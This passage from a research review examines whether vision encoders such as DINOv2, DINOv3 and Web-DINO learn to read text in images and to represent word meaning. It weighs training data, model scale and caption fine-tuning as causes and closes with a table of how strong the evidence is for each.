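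The differences are smallest on TextVQA, probably because a language model can guess many of the benchmark's answers from the scene. A Web-DINO model trained only on ImageNet scored about 45% on TextVQA but less than 5% on OCRBench.

This seems to conflict with the BLIP experiment, in which text in the images hardly helped unless the captions repeated it. The training objectives could explain the difference. A model that matches images to captions can ignore a sign that the caption doesn't mention, but Web-DINO has to predict hidden patches of the sign from the patches around them. The BLIP experiment also used only three million pairs, which may be too few to show a small effect.

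The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because selecting images with text also changes the subject matter, giving the model more posters and packaging and fewer landscapes. Training a second model on the same images with the text removed by inpainting would separate the two effects. Fan and colleagues also didn't train CLIP on the selected images, so it is unclear how much captions would have added.

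### From DINOv2 to DINOv3

These tests of reading don't require an encoder to know what words mean. As described earlier, the largest DINOv3 models group printed words by meaning and DINOv2 doesn't, although neither was trained on captions. The difference in their training images is an obvious possible cause.

Most of DINOv2's training images resemble those in existing research collections, and Fan and colleagues describe the training set as closely aligned with standard vision tests. For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. They clustered these by visual similarity and sampled evenly across the clusters to get about 1.7 billion. They then added 28.5 million images similar to those in research collections, along with ImageNet and a set of street photographs.

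People often add words to the pictures they post on Instagram, such as place names on travel pictures. Gjølbye and colleagues suggest that an encoder could learn what a word means from such images by associating it with the things around it or with other words in the same image. For example, an encoder could connect "Berlin" with "Germany" from a poster that prints both, even if the poster shows nothing typical of either.

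However, it is unclear how many images in either collection contain text. Between the two versions, Meta also increased the size of the largest model from 1.1 to 6.7 billion parameters, widened the patches from 14 to 16 pixels, changed how the network encodes position, and added Gram anchoring. The comparison therefore can't show that the images caused the difference.

Siméoni and colleagues have already trained models that could help to settle whether training images lead a model to group words by meaning. To compare ways of selecting images, they trained the same seven-billion-parameter network on several collections, including 139 million images chosen by DINOv2's method and DINOv3's final mixture. The models trained on these two collections were almost equally good at recognising ImageNet objects (86.7% and 87.2%). If only the second model grouped words by meaning, the images would be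 the likely cause. However, the training runs were short, so it may be that neither model does.

### Why scale doesn't explain word meaning

Within the DINOv3 family, larger models seem to capture more word meaning. DINOv3-B shows almost none of the word meaning found in DINOv3-H, and DINOv3-L is in between, even though Siméoni and colleagues trained all the smaller models to imitate the largest one.

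Model size doesn't explain the differences between families. DINOv2-G is larger than DINOv3-H, with 40 layers and 1,536 entries per token compared with 32 and 1,280, but only DINOv3-H clearly represents word meaning. Web-DINO-1B has the same dimensions as DINOv2-G and doesn't clearly represent word meaning either, although about half of its training images contain readable text. Training on many images with text is therefore not enough either.

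A larger network and more text in the training images might together be enough for an encoder to link words to objects, since Karki and colleagues found that the largest Web-DINO model does so. Gjølbye and colleagues tested a version of Web-DINO-1B trained on the unfiltered images. Running the same test on a version trained only on images with text would show whether more text can make up for a smaller network.

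Size also doesn't predict how well DINOv3 models link words to objects. DINOv3-H did about twice as well on this test as the larger model it learned from, possibly because the larger model represents the link in a form that cosine similarity doesn't capture well. A researcher could check this by training a mapping between words and objects on some of the names and testing it on the rest.

### Adding captions afterwards

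Gjølbye and colleagues also tested whether captions can add word meaning to encoders trained without them. They fine-tuned ten image-only encoders to match photographs to captions, and removed every photograph in which a text detector found writing. The encoders could therefore learn about objects from the captions but had little opportunity to learn to read. The researchers ran the training separately with written captions and with spoken versions of the same captions.

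Of the ten encoders, only DINOv3-H changed more than slightly; the rest included all three DINOv2 models. With four images per word, DINOv3-H originally found about 2% of synonyms among a word's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 11% after training with written captions and 8% with spoken ones. It also grouped nouns by category better. It found fewer capitals after training with written captions, but the drop was smaller than the typical variation between font settings.

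A likely explanation is that DINOv3-H already placed printed words near the objects they name. If training on captions rearranged the representations of objects, the words could have moved with them. In DINOv2, printed words have no such connection, so the same training would leave them where they were. This is an inference, and Gjølbye and colleagues say their results don't show whether training brought out existing knowledge or taught new knowledge.

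The experiment also lacks a run on the same photographs without useful captions, such as shuffled ones, so some of the improvement in DINOv3-H could come from further training on everyday photographs. The result for the other nine encoders is easier to interpret. It shows that brief caption training on images without text doesn't usually lead an encoder to represent word meaning.

### Which causes have controlled evidence?

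| Possible cause | Strongest comparison | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million images | A causal effect on reading, at least in small models |
| Captions that repeat the text | BLIP on different sets of three million pairs | Probably causal, though the size of the text may differ too |
| Images with text, without captions | Web-DINO on all images and on those with readable text | Probably causal, though the subject matter changes too |
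| Size and length of training | Web-DINO models trained on the same two billion images | A causal effect on reading |
| DINOv3's training images | DINOv2 and DINOv3 | Only a correlation with word meaning |
| Skill at recognising objects | 114 public CLIP models | Only a correlation with reading |

These studies tested whether an encoder could identify words, answer questions about them or relate their meanings. None measured whether it represents the presence of text. The researchers used other models to make the yes-or-no judgements about readable text when choosing training images.

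Those judgements could still provide labels for a presence probe. A researcher could train one on Web-DINO's class token and apply the controls for blank signs and unreadable text. Running such a probe on the 32 saved versions of each of Park and colleagues' CLIP models would also show whether an encoder learns to detect text before it learns to read it.

The Web-DINO models trained on selected images would be especially interesting to test. Nearly all of their training images contain text, so the presence of text hardly helps distinguish one image from another. These models' class tokens might therefore represent the presence of text less clearly than the unfiltered model's do, even though these models are better at reading text. Their patch tokens might not show the same loss, because most images with text also have areas without it.
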